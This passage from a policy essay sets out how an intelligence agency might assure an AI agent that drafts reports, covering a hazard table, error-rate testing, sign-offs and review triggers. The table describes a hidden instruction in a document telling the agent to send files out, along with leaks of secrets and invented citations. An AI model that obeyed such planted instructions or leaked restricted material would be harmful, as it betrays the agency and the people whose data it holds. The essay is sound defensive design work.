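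ODNI's Directive 505 already requires agencies to accept reports of AI misuse, anonymously where appropriate, and to tell users how to report poor performance. But it doesn't promise to protect people who report their own mistakes, a promise that persuaded pilots to take part in aviation incident reporting.

### An illustration: an agent that drafts reports

This example combines the borrowed methods. The agency, the agent and all the numbers are invented.

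An analyst asks the agent a question, such as whether a militia is buying drones. The agent searches three classified databases and drafts a report that cites a source for each claim. The analyst checks and edits the draft before anyone else sees it. The agency's 200 analysts would use the agent for 10,000 drafts a year, each with about 20 claims.

The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure* warns about several of the hazards below, including summaries that reveal restricted information, documents that an attacker has altered, and invented citations. The agency sets a scenario that the system must withstand for some hazards and a measurable limit for others.

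| Hazard | Scenario or limit | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A document contains a hidden instruction to send files out | Scenario: the agent obeys. No file may leave | No connection to outside networks, and no power to change or send files |
| A draft reveals secrets to someone without clearance | Scenario: the agent requests every document. It may receive only those the analyst could open | The databases check the analyst's clearance at each search. The agent keeps no memory between tasks, and each draft carries the strictest marking of the documents it used |
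| An officer looks up a former partner | Scenario: the officer gives a false reason. Someone else must notice within a week | A separate office reviews all searches for private individuals |
| A draft names an innocent person as a suspect | Scenario: the analyst approves it. Nobody may act on the name yet | A second analyst works from the original documents without seeing the draft |
| A source doesn't support the claim that cites it | Limit: 1 in 1,000 claims in finished reports | An automatic citation check, then the analyst |
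| The agent overlooks an important report | Limit: on 500 old questions, it must find the key report at least as often as analysts did alone | A second search for evidence against the draft's conclusion |

The limit in the last row compares the agent with the analysts' current performance, because keeping the old method also means missing some threats.

In tests, sources fail to support 1% of the agent's claims. The automatic check catches 70% of these errors, which leaves errors in 0.3% of claims. If analysts catch 80% of the rest, 0.06% reach finished reports, and the agent passes. But as with the message classifier's two checks, the errors that the first check misses are probably harder to catch. If analysts catch only half of them, 0.15% get through and the agent fails, so testers have to examine finished reports.

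To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, evaluators could check 3,000 claims and require that none be wrong. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.06%, which meets the standard, would fail that test about five times in six. A fairer test would check 30,000 claims and allow up to 20 errors, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes a claim.

Two officials then sign, neither of whom runs the project. The authorising official accepts the security risks, as they do now. A senior official responsible for the quality of the agency's reports signs a statement accepting the risk of errors, given as about 120 unsupported claims a year in finished reports. Reviewers from another agency and the civil liberties officer attach any objections, and the signatories must answer them in writing. This follows the Navy's rule that dissent has to be heard before a submarine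 sails.

A new model version can go into use without new signatures if it passes every test in a plan that the reviewers approved in advance. Any of these events triggers a new review:

- The agent gets access to another database, or a new power such as sending email.
- A new version fails a test, or the plan doesn't cover the change.
- Monthly samples suggest an error rate above 1 in 1,000, even if the rate has crept up slowly.
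- Another agency reports a serious failure in the same model.
- A year passes without a review.

The monthly samples are meant to catch drift. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases.

### Would this slow agencies down?

An agency chief could object that all this takes too long and turns into paperwork. If the agent saves two hours a draft, analysts lose 10,000 hours during a six-month review, and they may miss a warning that someone would otherwise have spotted. Rivals may not wait for the review to finish. Busy staff learn to write whatever gets a form approved, and reviewers with fifty files to read stop reading them closely. People in the Navy's submarine programme grew complacent even though they all remembered a disaster, so people in an AI programme that has never had one could become complacent faster.

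The best reply is that the agency can start using the agent before finishing every check. Engineers can confirm within weeks that it has no route to an outside network and that the databases enforce clearances. Half the analysts could then start using it, with a second person checking the sources in each finished report. Their reports would supply the 30,000 claims needed for the accuracy test in under four months. The test would take 1,000 hours, while the agent would save 20,000 hours a year once everyone had it. Updates would be quicker to check because the agency would already have agreed on the tests.

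Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, makes a similar point in CFR's assessment of the June 2026 memorandum, which he reads as requiring speed and safeguards together. But starting early is safe only when the agency can isolate the system. An agent that must browse the open internet or send messages can't start this way, and reviewing it properly will cause real delay. In an emergency, an agency head could allow a named mission to use such a tool for 30 days, provided the full review has already started. The permission should lapse automatically, because unlimited renewals would let agencies treat every mission as an emergency.

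The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because no rule can make people read carefully. The paperwork in the illustration is fairly short, with one table, one set of test results, one change plan and a signed statement with the objections attached. Simple tools need less paperwork. A program that summarises public news and has no access to classified files might need only an inventory entry and an occasional check of its output.

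An agency can also find out whether its reviews work. It could count how many led to a refusal or a change in the system, and drop any document that hasn't affected a decision in two years. It could give reviewers a test system with a known fault, such as a database that doesn't check clearances, and see whether they approve it.
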